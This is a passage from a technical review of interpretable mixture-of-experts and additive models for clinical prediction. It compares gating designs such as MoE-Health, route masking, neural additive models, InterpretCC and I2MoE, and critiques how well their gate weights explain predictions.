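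A journal version, *A mixture of views network with applications to multi-view medical imaging* (2020), added a second task, marking the damage that multiple sclerosis causes in the white matter of the brain. It reports better results on both tasks than earlier methods of combining views. The survey *Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* (2020) describes the same alternatives: some networks join the features of several views, others average the outputs of separate networks, one per view, and the mixture of views uses a gate.

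The 2018 paper proposed a way to fuse data and evaluated it on accuracy. It reported no gate weights for individual women and did not test whether the weights explain the model's predictions. One test would have been to ask radiologists which image in each pair showed the cluster more clearly, then check whether the gate gave that image more weight.

In some later work on mammograms, the "gate" does not respond to the individual patient at all. Yeoh, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *RADIFUSION*, estimate breast cancer risk from four images, two of each breast, along with earlier screenings. Their model combines the four scores as

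risk = σ( (a(X_LC + X_RC) + b(X_LO + X_RO)) / (2a + 2b) )

where σ turns a score into a probability, L and R stand for left and right, and C and O for the craniocaudal and oblique views. Training sets a and b once, and they are then the same for every woman. They can show which angle is more useful in general, but they cannot explain why the model gave a particular woman a high risk. The full system had an AUROC of 0.905 for cancers within one year, in a test on 1,749 women from the Stockholm region.

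### A finding that appears only in comparison

Some findings are visible only when images are compared. Yeoh and colleagues note that cancer typically develops in only one breast, while healthy breasts usually look alike. A dense patch could therefore be harmless if both breasts have it but suspicious if only one does.

Suppose women are equally likely to have no patch, a patch on both sides, a patch on the left only or a patch on the right only. Those with a patch on just one side have cancer, and the others do not. Half the women with a patch on the left have cancer, and so do half the women without one, so the best estimate from an expert that reads only the left image is 0.5 for everyone. The same is true of the expert for the right image. Any weighted average of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, so changing the gate weights does not change the prediction.

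A single network on the joined features could easily learn this rule, but a mixture of views cannot learn it through competent single-view experts, because its estimate always lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs. The gate could make the comparison if one expert always gave a high risk and the other a low one, but then the expert outputs would carry no information about the images, and the extra training term discourages this.

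Yeoh and colleagues address asymmetry by adding up the risk scores of each breast's two images and taking the difference between left and right. Halfway through training, they use this difference to remove from the training data the healthy women whose scores are most asymmetrical. This works when one breast's images look more suspicious on their own. In the imagined population, however, every image would score 0.5 and the difference would be zero, because single-image scores lose the information needed for the comparison. Several later designs address this more directly by adding an expert for combined information.

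### Hospital records with missing sources

Hospital patients often lack an entire source of data. Wang and Yang (2025), in *MoE-Health*, assembled 31,088 admissions from MIMIC-IV with up to three sources: structured records (such as vital signs, laboratory values and medications), clinical notes and chest X-rays. The totals they report imply this breakdown:

| Sources available | Admissions |
|---|---|
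| Records, notes and X-ray | 11,636 |
| Records and notes | 12,160 |
| Records only | 6,711 |
| Records and X-ray | 581 |

Only 37.4 per cent of admissions have all three types of data. A model that needs complete data would exclude the rest, and those patients may differ from the others, since doctors decide whether to order an X-ray based on the patient's condition.

MoE-Health has one expert for each combination of sources instead of one for each source. It works in three steps:

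1. A separate network turns each source into a list of numbers. If a source is missing, a learned placeholder takes its place.
2. Each expert trains first on patients who have its particular combination of sources.
3. All the parts then train together. The gate and the experts receive the joined lists, and the model averages the outputs of the two experts with the largest gate weights.

An expert for several sources can compare them, which solves the problem of the previous section. But the gate weights become harder to interpret, because the model always uses two experts and each patient has only one combination of sources. At least one of the two experts was therefore first trained on patients with different data. For example, part of the prediction for a patient without an X-ray could come from the expert for records and X-rays. That expert had at most 581 admissions to specialise on,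 and a load-balancing penalty pushes the gate to use it more often than such a rare combination warrants.

MoE-Health had the highest AUROC of the compared methods on all three of its tasks, though the leads were small and Wang and Yang give no margins of error:

| Task | MoE-Health | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.818 | 0.806 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 0.794 | 0.782 |
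| Readmission within 30 days | 0.643 | 0.638 |

The result for death needs some caution because the model's input may include the last hours of some patients' lives. The paper defines the outcome as death within 48 hours of admission, and the input data cover the same 48 hours.

Wang and Yang also removed parts of the model and measured how this affected its predictions of death. Replacing the specialised experts with general ones lowered AUROC from 0.818 to 0.735, and averaging all the experts without a gate lowered it to 0.765. Using only the top expert lowered it to 0.801, which suggests that the simpler explanation from a single expert would reduce AUROC by about 0.017 here.

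These tests show that specialisation and the gate help prediction, but not what the gate responds to. Wang and Yang leave the analysis of the gate's decisions to future work.

### Psychotherapy notes and questionnaires

Ajirak, Bein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, treat the form of the data as something the gate can choose. Their model predicts scores on two standard questionnaires, one for depression (0 to 27 points) and one for anxiety (0 to 21), from therapists' notes and structured assessments. It has four data paths:

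- the notes alone
- the structured answers alone
- the answers rewritten as sentences and added to the notes
- the notes converted to numbers and added to the answers

Each of the four paths can lead to two separate models, one for each outcome, or to one model that learns both outcomes together, which makes eight experts. One gate weighs the four paths, and another weighs the two set-ups within each path. An expert's weight is its path's weight multiplied by its set-up's weight. If the first gate gives a path 0.6 and the second gives the shared set-up 0.7, that expert's weight is 0.42.

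The table shows the typical error (root-mean-square error) in points on each scale:

| Model | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Notes alone | 4.60 | 4.10 |
| Answers alone | 4.08 | 3.85 |
| Notes as numbers, with answers | 3.80 | 3.58 |
| Answers as sentences, with notes | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Gates over all eight experts | 3.62 | 3.34 |

Most of the improvement comes from using both sources. The gates reduce the error by only 0.04 and 0.08 points more than the best fixed path does, differences too small for a patient or therapist to notice.

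The path weights also give limited information about the sources. Two of the four paths contain both the notes and the answers, so a large weight on either path does not show which source mattered. The model also uses the same path weights for both outcomes. In a simulation by Ajirak and colleagues, one outcome depended only on the numbers and the other only on the text. The gates correctly favoured separate models for the two outcomes, but a single set of path weights could not show that the outcomes had different sources.

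Ajirak and colleagues report that, in the psychotherapy data, the gate relied on language models for patients with detailed notes and on the structured scores for patients with minimal notes. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how often it happened.

The data are a larger problem. The original programme treated 534 health-care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the paper's limitations section, the evaluation mixed genuine records with synthetic ones. According to an appendix, the team used the clinical outcomes only as a basis for synthetic data, not directly for training or evaluation. A language model wrote the synthetic notes from summaries of the numbers, and the published example prompt includes the depression and anxiety scores, so a note can contain the answer that the paper's model is supposed to predict. The team then kept only the samples on which its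 own trained model was confident. Results on such data are weak evidence of how the gate would treat real therapists' notes.

### Routes that can be switched off

In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026) test their weights by removing sources from a trained model. The sources are hourly measurements, clinical notes and chest X-rays from MIMIC-IV, and every stay they use has all three. One task is to predict death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of 6,677 stays. The other is to identify 25 conditions from the full data of 11,230 stays.

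The model has ten routes, which act as its experts. Three use one source each, one combines all three sources, and six combine two sources. Each pair of sources has two routes because the direction matters. The "X-ray given notes" route starts with the X-ray and adjusts its representation using the notes, while "notes given X-ray" does the reverse.

Each route r produces a list of numbers, eᵣ, and the model combines the lists for each outcome:

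d = Σᵣ Rᵣ αᵣ eᵣ

The activation αᵣ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the route is active for this patient. The coefficient Rᵣ measures how relevant the route is to the outcome, and the coefficients sum to one. Hooman and colleagues call the product αᵣRᵣ the effective weight. A final layer turns d into a probability.

These weights relate less directly to the prediction than those in the mammography network, where each weight multiplies a probability and the contributions add up to the risk. Here, each weight multiplies a list of numbers that the final layer must still convert into a prediction. A route with an effective weight of 0.4 does not necessarily account for 40 per cent of the risk, since its numbers may be small or another route may cancel them out.

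Route masking gives a more direct test:

1. Train the model on patients with all three sources, then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a source to hide, such as the X-rays.
3. Switch off every route that uses it. Hiding the X-rays removes six routes: the X-ray route, four of the pairs and the three-source route. Measurements, notes and the two routes that pair them remain.
4. Rescale the remaining coefficients so that they sum to one. If they were 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.
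5. Compute the predictions again and compare them with the originals.

Hooman and colleagues also look at how the weights shift after masking. This shift is weaker evidence than the change in predictions, because the weights have to sum to one. In the example, the weight on notes would double whether or not the notes can replace the missing X-ray.

Masking had these effects on AUROC:

| Sources kept | Death in intensive care | Average for 25 conditions |
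|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Measurements and X-rays | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Measurements only | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| X-rays only | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The model predicted death better from measurements alone than from measurements and X-rays together, by more than the reported margins of error. X-rays should not make a well-trained model worse. This probably happened because the model was never trained with some of its routes switched off, so masking disturbs it as well as removing information. A fall in AUROC when a source is masked therefore overstates how much that source contributes.

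The F1 scores for individual conditions are more informative. F1 combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Condition | All sources | Without X-rays | Without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Liver disease | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
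| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The model's predictions of respiratory failure depend on the X-rays, as a doctor would expect. Its predictions of acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, depend far more on the notes. Hiding the notes lowered F1 by 80.3 per cent, while hiding the X-rays lowered it by only 1.6 per cent. This is surprising because the model gave 40 per cent of its weight to the route "X-ray given notes", from which a reader could reasonably conclude that the chest X-ray mattered.

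Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by relying on particular words in the notes. They excluded discharge summaries because these state the diagnoses, but the remaining notes cover the whole stay and include radiology reports, so a report on a brain scan could name the stroke. The weight correctly indicated a route that used the notes, but only masking showed that the X-rays in that route contributed almost nothing.

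Hooman and colleagues never mask the measurements while keeping both the notes and the X-rays, on the grounds that intensive care units always have measurements. That is reasonable for a test of missing data, but an auditor would also want to know how much the model relies on the measurements when the other two sources are available. For complications of medical care, for example, the measurements route received 32 per cent of the weight, but no masking result shows whether the predictions depended on it that much.

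## Experts that each read one factor or group of factors

A single view can contain dozens of factors, so a doctor who learns that a predicted risk depends on the laboratory values still does not know whether it depends on potassium, lactate or the white cell count. The finest division gives each expert one factor, or a small named group such as the tests of kidney function. Each expert's output can depend only on its own factors, so when the model uses an expert, it is using those factors. However, a factor can also affect the predicted risk through the gate, as in a mixture of views.

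### One small network for each factor

The neural additive model has no gate at all. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train a small network for each factor and add up the outputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted risk, b is a baseline and fᵢ is the network that takes factor xᵢ as input. The left side is the log-odds of p, which has no upper or lower limit. Each network's output averages zero over the training patients, so a positive output raises the risk above the baseline and a negative one lowers it.

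Suppose the baseline is −2.0 and a patient's age adds 0.8, urea adds 0.5 and blood pressure subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.0, which corresponds to a risk of 27 per cent. Without the urea term, the total would be −1.5, or 18 per cent.

The same urea level adds 0.5 for every patient, whatever their age or blood pressure. The graphs of the fᵢ therefore show exactly how the model computes its predictions. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues also adds up a curve for each factor, and Caruana and Hinton both worked on the neural version. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves, but hospital data contain real jumps, for example in how risk varies with bilirubin, so the team also designed units whose output can change sharply.

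Agarwal and colleagues used MIMIC-II, a forerunner of MIMIC-IV, to predict death in intensive care. Their model scored 0.830, compared with 0.791 for logistic regression, 0.832 for an ordinary deep network and 0.844 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They describe these scores as areas under the precision-recall curve. The scores are probably AUROCs, though, because Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, report nearly the same values for the same methods simply as AUC.

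### What a sum cannot express

A sum cannot represent a factor whose effect depends on another factor. In the earlier example, a dense patch is suspicious only when it appears in just one breast. The left network outputs L(1) with a patch and L(0) without one, and the right network outputs R(1) or R(0) in the same way. The two suspicious cases score L(1) + R(0) and L(0) + R(1), and the two harmless cases score L(1) + R(1) and L(0) + R(0). Both pairs add up to the same total, so the suspicious cases cannot both score higher than the harmless ones.

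Xiong and colleagues show the size of the problem with simulated data:

y = 2 sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂) + 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂² + noise

A neural additive model had a typical error of 1.01. The first term has a standard deviation of 1 and averages to zero over either factor, so the model missed essentially all of it.

One remedy is to add networks that read two factors each, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 136 for 17 factors to 1,596 for 57. Agarwal and colleagues left pairs out to keep their paper focused, and suggested that future work look for a few crucial ones. According to *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), the computation needed for pairs makes training intractable when there are many factors. That paper adds a layer that selects factors during training, so the model needs fewer networks.

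### Weights that match a rise in error

Another way to let factors affect one another is to add a gate. Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, compute the prediction as

y = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ)

where fᵢ(xᵢ) is the output of the expert for factor or group i, and aᵢ is its gate weight. The gate reads the outputs and internal representations of all the experts, so the weight on urea can depend on the patient's age.

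Schwab and colleagues warn that ordinary training gives the gate no incentive to make its weights match the importance of the factors. They therefore set a target for each weight, using an idea that Clive Granger published in 1969: X counts as a cause of Y if including X improves the prediction of Y. The method has five steps:

1. An auxiliary network predicts the outcome from the internal representations of all the experts. Call its error ε.
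2. For each expert i, another auxiliary network makes the same prediction without that expert's representation. Call its error ε₋ᵢ.
3. The rise in error is Δᵢ = ε₋ᵢ − ε.
4. The target weight is ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ.
5. Training minimises L = (1 − α) L_pred + α D(ω, a), where L_pred is the prediction error, D measures the distance between the targets and the gate weights, and α sets the balance between the two.

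If the error is 0.20 with every expert, 0.50 without lactate, 0.30 without age and 0.20 without sodium, the rises are 0.30, 0.10 and 0. The targets are then 0.75 for lactate, 0.25 for age and 0 for sodium.

Computing the targets requires the true outcome, so for a new patient the gate can only estimate them. Leaving out an expert can reduce the error for one patient by chance, and the formula then gives a negative target, which no gate weight can match. Despite its name, the method measures predictive value rather than causation. Asthma would pass Granger's test in the pneumonia data because it helped predict who survived.

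Neither health-related test predicted a patient's future risk. One forecast the next month's prescriptions at English medical practices, using six experts that split 585 factors, such as past demand, weather and online searches. The squared correlation between the gate weights and their targets was 0.84 with the extra training term and 0.19 without it. Adding the term raised the forecasting error slightly, from 33.1 to 33.9 per cent, while an ordinary network's error was 32.9 per cent.

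The other test classified five types of cancer from the activity of 100 genes in 801 people, with one expert for each gene:

| Model | Error rate | Top ten genes with a published link to the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | |
| Mixture without the targets | 4.9% | 2 |
| Mixture with the targets | 2.2% | 10 |
| SHAP applied to the mixture with the targets | | 8 |

Without the targets, the gate gave all its weight to a single gene for each cancer type. The targets prevented this and more than halved the error rate. With only 161 test patients, the three error rates amount to about two, eight, and three or four mistakes. The published links show that the genes matter in the disease, but they are weaker evidence that the model relied on them.

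The gate produces its weights as part of the prediction, so explaining the gene test took 3 seconds of computing time, compared with 6,119 seconds for SHAP.

### Switches for factors and groups

Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) use the gate in *InterpretCC* as a set of switches. They want the model to support statements of the form "the prediction is X because, and only because, of A and B". The design has two versions.

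In feature gating, the gate reads the record and gives each factor a score. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the factor is on. Training adds random noise to the scores, which lets the model learn on-off choices by small adjustments. The prediction is

ŷ = f(m₁x₁, m₂x₂, …, mₙxₙ)

where mⱼ is zero if factor j is off. A penalty on active factors keeps their number small, and the number can differ between patients. The network f can be of any kind, so a reader sees which factors entered it but not how it combined them. The paper's diagram shows a variant closer to a mixture of experts, in which each active factor has its own network and the model averages their predictions.

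In group routing, people divide the factors into groups that do not overlap before training starts, and each group has its own expert:

ŷ = Σₖ Gₖ(x) fₖ(xᵏ)

Here xᵏ contains the factors in group k, and Gₖ(x) is the group's gate weight. Every expert can contribute during training, but at prediction the model sets the weights of inactive groups to zero. An expert can represent any interaction within its group, so this version avoids the main weakness of a neural additive model as long as the interacting factors are in the same group.

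The health-related test used 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.7% |
| Neural additive model | 88.8% |
| Feature gating | 78.2% |
| Group routing | 94.9% |

Feature gating used about 12 of the 30 measurements per patient and was 11.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. Group routing was 5.2 points more accurate than the ordinary network, but a test set of one tenth of the data has only about 57 patients, so the difference is about three patients. The ordinary network may also have been a weak comparison, since Chatterjee and colleagues obtained 0.94 with a random forest using only ten measurements from what appears to be the same dataset.

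The words "only because" are too strong for either version, since the gate takes every factor as input. If the gate learns to use the blood pressure expert when urea is high and the age expert otherwise, the urea expert is always off and urea never appears in the explanation. Yet urea can still substantially alter the predicted risk, because it determines which expert the model uses.

### Several experts for each factor

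Xiong and colleagues start from the neural additive model and give each factor several experts, four in their main experiments:

oᵢ(x) = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) fᵢₖ(xᵢ)

ŷ = b + Σᵢ oᵢ(x)

The function fᵢₖ is expert k for factor i, and its only input is that factor. The gate weights rᵢₖ sum to one for each factor and depend on the whole record. The term oᵢ is factor i's total effect on the prediction.

Suppose two experts read a high urea value, and one outputs 0.2 and the other 0.9. If a young patient's gate weights are 0.9 and 0.1, urea adds 0.27. If an older patient's are 0.2 and 0.8, the same urea value adds 0.76. The graph for urea is therefore a band, and at each urea value every patient's contribution lies between the lowest and highest expert outputs.

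This is enough to solve the one-sided patch problem. The factor "patch on the left" gets two experts. One raises the risk when there is a patch and lowers it when there is none, and the other does the opposite. The gate selects the first expert if the right breast is clear and the second if it has a patch. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with enough experts, this design can approximate any sum of effects from single factors and pairs.

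In that solution, however, the explanation attributes the whole effect to the left breast. A mirror-image model would make the same predictions but attribute the whole effect to the right breast. The contributions add up exactly in both models, so an exact sum is not enough to determine which factor an interaction should be attributed to.

A penalty controls how far the model departs from a plain sum:

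λ × the average of (fᵢₖ(xᵢ) − f̄ᵢ(xᵢ))²

where f̄ᵢ is the mean output of factor i's experts, and the average covers all patients, factors and experts. As λ grows, the experts for each factor become alike. The gate then has nothing to choose between, and the band narrows to a single curve.

To measure the result, Xiong and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in each factor's effect its own value explains, and average this over the factors. This additivity score is 1 for a plain sum. They report it for a dataset of Californian house prices:

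| λ | Additivity | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

They recommend starting with λ at 0.1. At that setting, other factors account for almost half of the variation in a typical factor's effect, so a reader can learn rather little about a particular house from the graph for one factor. Raising λ to 1 would make the model somewhat more additive and reduce its accuracy very slightly.

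The hospital datasets were MIMIC-II, with 24,508 cases and 17 factors, and MIMIC-III, with 27,348 cases and 57 factors. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| Neural additive model | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.847 | 0.825 |
| Boosted trees with pairs of factors | 0.848 | 0.821 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.819 |

The new design matches XGBoost and the model with pairs. Its lead over the neural additive model is 0.013 on MIMIC-II, about the size of the reported variation between test runs, and 0.012 on MIMIC-III, where the variation was smaller. Xiong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for both datasets but reported no additivity scores for either, so the size of the trade-off between accuracy and additivity for hospital patients is unknown.

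They also count the graphs a reader needs for a full explanation. With 17 factors, their model needs 17, while a model with all pairs needs 153. This comparison makes their model look easier to explain than it is, because a band shows only the range of a factor's possible effects. To learn why a patient falls at a particular point in the band, the reader has to examine how every other factor influences the gate.

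### When two factors carry the same signal

Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose that they carry exactly the same signal, that a model also reads lactate, and that leaving out experts has these effects:

| Left out | Error | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | |
| Creatinine | 0.20 | 0 |
| Urea | 0.20 | 0 |
| Lactate | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Creatinine and urea | 0.50 | 0.30 |

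The formula of Schwab and colleagues would set targets of 0 for creatinine, 0 for urea and 1 for lactate, because it gives no credit to either of two factors that can replace each other. A doctor would conclude that kidney function did not matter, although it matters far more than lactate. Schwab and colleagues point out that the formula does give equal credit to two factors that improve the prediction only in combination.

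Predictions can also get worse, because the gate weight multiplies the expert's output. If training pushes both kidney weights to zero, the model loses the kidney signal, even though only one of the two tests was unnecessary. The prediction term in the training objective counteracts this, and an expert can offset a small weight with a large output. The final weights would then depend partly on α and on the course of training.

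The same difficulty affects any measure that leaves out one factor and retrains. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that in a linear model the measure equals the factor's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other factors cannot predict. For two factors on a standard scale with a coefficient of 1 and correlation r, this is 1 − r²:

| Correlation | Measured importance |
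|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

The coefficient is the same in every row. Simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also show that a factor's measured importance shrinks when its correlation with another factor rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a value of zero is technically correct, since a perfect duplicate can be dropped without making predictions worse. But they worry that users will take it to mean the model ignores the factor. They find that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, do not solve the problem. If the outcome depends on one of ten identical factors, that factor receives only a tenth of the credit, and the other nine can receive credit even though the outcome does not depend on them.

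Whether a factor should get zero importance depends on the question. In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) distinguish a factor's importance to the prediction task from its importance to a particular model. A hospital deciding whether to stop measuring urea should retrain the model without it. An auditor checking whether the current model uses urea should keep the model fixed and shuffle the urea values among patients. Bladen and colleagues show that in linear models, correlation with other factors lowers the importance measured by retraining, while the importance measured by shuffling depends only on the factor's coefficient and spread.

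One model might use creatinine and urea equally while another uses only creatinine. Retraining without urea gives urea zero importance in both cases. Shuffling urea's values worsens the first model's predictions and leaves the second's unchanged, so it correctly distinguishes the two. Schwab and colleagues' auxiliary networks learn to predict without the missing expert, so their targets reflect the task more than the model. Hooman and colleagues' route masking keeps the trained model fixed and is closer to the auditor's test.

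Shuffling has its own drawback, because it creates patients who hardly exist, such as someone with very high creatinine and normal urea. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain", partly because the corrected measures can be badly biased where there are few real cases.

A more direct remedy is to leave out both factors together. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the effects of leaving out each factor separately, then subtracts the effect of leaving out both. In the kidney example, this gives 0 + 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. A strongly negative result indicates that the factors are important but can replace each other, while a positive result indicates an interaction.

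Redundant factors cause different problems in the other designs. In a neural additive model, the creatinine curve, the urea curve or both together could carry the signal, and the predictions would be the same. Agarwal and colleagues plot the curves from many trained copies on one graph, which would at least reveal such disagreement. In feature gating, the penalty on active factors favours switching on only one of the two tests, but retraining could change which one. Xiong and colleagues found that their model's predictions stayed accurate when factors were correlated, but they did not test whether the model attributed those predictions to the right factor.

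### Who draws the groups

Placing creatinine and urea in one "kidney function" group solves the problem in the example. Leaving out the group raises the error by 0.30, so the targets become 0.88 for kidney function and 0.12 for lactate, instead of 0 for creatinine, 0 for urea and 1 for lactate. Because regrouping the factors changes the targets even when the patients and outcomes stay the same, an error-based weight needs to be interpreted alongside the list of groups. Redundancy between groups can still hide a signal.

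Swamy and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how much the choice matters, although it comes from education. They predicted whether students would pass four online courses, using 45 measures of behaviour, and grouped the measures in three ways. One grouping followed the research papers that had introduced the measures, another used behaviour patterns from the literature on learning, and GPT-4 produced the third. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for students who passed and students who failed:

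| Course | By paper | By behaviour pattern | By GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signal processing | 82.4% | 82.3% | 84.9% |
| Geomatics | 69.6% | 81.6% | 81.2% |
| Household water treatment | 78.3% | 72.3% | 75.1% |
| African cities | 69.9% | 72.1% | 71.0% |

No grouping was best for every course. The paper's main results use the best grouping for each course, so they somewhat overstate how well group routing would perform if the grouping had to be chosen in advance.

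For digital signal processing, the three models' accuracies are within each other's margins of error, but their explanations differ. With GPT-4's groups, the model relied most often on "competency". With the behaviour patterns, effort, proactivity, consistency and control each had more than half of the weight when active. With the groups by paper, the measures from one earlier study dominated. A teacher could draw different conclusions about the same students from these models, and accuracy gives little reason to prefer one explanation.

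Group size also affects how informative an explanation is. GPT-4 put more than 20 measures in "interaction patterns" and only two in "assessment behaviour", so a reader learns much less from knowing that the model used the larger group.

The name of a group can also be wrong. In the breast cancer test, Swamy and colleagues treated the 30 measurements as ten from each of three cell nuclei and gave each nucleus an expert. But the dataset is usually described as ten properties measured across many nuclei, each summarised by its mean, standard error and largest values. If that description is right, an explanation that attributes a prediction to "cell 3" refers to a set of summary statistics, not a cell. Teachers in a user study preferred InterpretCC's explanations to those of two other designs, but a familiar label can be persuasive even when it doesn't fit the data. Someone who knows how the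 measurements were made has to check the groups before the model is trained.

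## Experts for separate, shared and combined information

Experts defined by their inputs work poorly when factors carry the same signal, such as creatinine and urea, or when a finding appears only in comparison, such as a patch in just one breast. Some researchers therefore use interaction experts, each assigned to a kind of information rather than to an input. With clinical notes and laboratory values, for example, one expert is meant to capture information found only in the notes, another the information that both sources share, and a third the information that emerges only when the two are combined.

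### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The division comes from information theory, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds holds one bit of uncertainty, and a perfect test removes all of it. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, distinguished three kinds of information that two sources can give about an outcome. With two yes-or-no tests, A and B, the simplest cases are these:

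- **Unique:** A is positive exactly when the patient has the disease, and B is a coin toss. A provides one bit and B provides nothing.
- **Redundant (shared):** both tests are positive exactly when the patient has the disease. Either one provides the whole bit, so the second adds nothing.
- **Synergistic (combined):** the four pairs of results are equally common, and the patient has the disease when exactly one test is positive. This rule is the exclusive-or. Each test alone leaves the odds even, but together they settle the diagnosis.

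The one-sided patch follows the exclusive-or rule. Real data usually mix the three kinds, and the amounts have to satisfy three equations:

I(Y; A, B) = U_A + U_B + R + S

I(Y; A) = U_A + R

I(Y; B) = U_B + R

Here I is the information that one or both tests give about the outcome Y, U_A and U_B are the unique parts, R is the redundant part and S is the synergistic part. Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns. The equations therefore have no single solution, as *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out. To solve them, researchers must also define one of the parts.

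The choice matters, as an example from Williams and Beer shows when put in medical terms. Suppose three diagnoses are equally likely. Test A detects only the first, test B detects only the second, and two negative results mean the third. Each test alone provides 0.918 bits, and the two together provide 1.585. Williams and Beer define the shared part as the least that either source reveals about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Bertschinger and colleagues proposed another definition in 2014, which starts from the unique part: the least that one test could add to the other, given how each relates to the diagnosis separately. The two definitions divide the same 1.585 bits differently:

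| Part | Williams and Beer | 2014 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.585 | 0.252 |
| Unique to A | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Unique to B | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Combined | 0.333 | 0 |

So the tests have either a third of a bit of combined information or none at all. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes a similar conflict in another small example, where several published measures count all the information each source provides on its own as shared, while others count it all as unique.

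### How I2MoE trains its experts

The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes an early design of this type, MMoE, which Yu and colleagues published in 2024. They were motivated by the results of a model that detected sarcasm from several sources. Its F1 score was about 89 per cent when the sources agreed and about 24 per cent when the sarcasm lay in their combination. MMoE first sorts the training cases by type, then trains one expert for each type.

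*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) merged the two stages and applied the result to medical data. The model has one expert for each view, one for shared information and one for combined information, so a model with laboratory values and notes has four experts. A separate network encodes each view as a list of numbers. Every expert and the gate receive the lists from all the views. The model uses soft routing.

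The experts start out with the same design, and they come to differ because training rewards different reactions to noise. For each training patient, the model computes every expert's output with the real data and then again with one view's list replaced by random numbers, taking each view in turn. The desired reactions are:

| Expert | Laboratory values replaced | Notes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to laboratory values | Output changes | Output stays |
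| Unique to notes | Output stays | Output changes |
| Shared | Output stays | Output stays |
| Combined | Output changes | Output changes |

With n views, training minimises

L = L_task + λ · (1/(n + 2)) · Σᵢ Lᵢ

where L_task is the error of the final prediction, Lᵢ measures how far expert i departs from its row of the table, and λ sets the strength of these rules. For classification, the shared expert's penalty is one minus the cosine similarity between its real-data and noisy outputs, averaged over the views. The combined expert's penalty is the average similarity itself, so training pushes those outputs apart. A unique expert has a triplet loss:

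max(0, d_other − d_own + m)

Here d_other is the change in the expert's output when another view is replaced, d_own is the change when its own view is replaced, and m is a margin. If m is 0.3 and d_own is 0.5, there is no penalty when d_other is 0.1, but there is a penalty of 0.2 when d_other is 0.4.

Xin and colleagues replaced the missing view with random numbers because zeros or averages might leave traces of it. On their Alzheimer's data, AUROC was 0.811 with random numbers, 0.771 with zeros and 0.764 with averages.

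### What the training rules leave open

Each expert can satisfy its rule without matching its name. Suppose the laboratory values include creatinine and the notes mention kidney failure. If an expert reads only the creatinine, its output stays the same when the notes are replaced and changes when the laboratory values are replaced. It therefore meets the rule for unique information perfectly, even though the notes carry the same signal. In the equations above, this expert can hold U + R rather than U alone.

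An expert that gives every patient the same output is unaffected by noise, so it satisfies the rule for shared information without carrying any. The combined expert can also satisfy its rule without capturing any interaction between the views. If it adds a score from the laboratory values to a score from the notes, replacing either view changes the total, but the effect of one view does not depend on the other, as it does in the exclusive-or. The task error discourages useless experts only to the extent that they make the final prediction worse.

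An appendix to the I2MoE paper links the rules to the formal parts of the decomposition, which are unique, redundant and synergistic information. The losses in that argument compare each expert's output with the true outcome. But in the full training objective, the rules compare an expert's outputs only with one another, so the link is loose.

Each expert in the mixture-of-views network receives only its own image, so it cannot use the other views. I2MoE's expert for the notes also receives the laboratory values and is only trained to ignore them. Training penalises the expert when its output changes with those values, but the penalty is averaged over the training patients and competes with accuracy, so the output may still depend on them for some patients.

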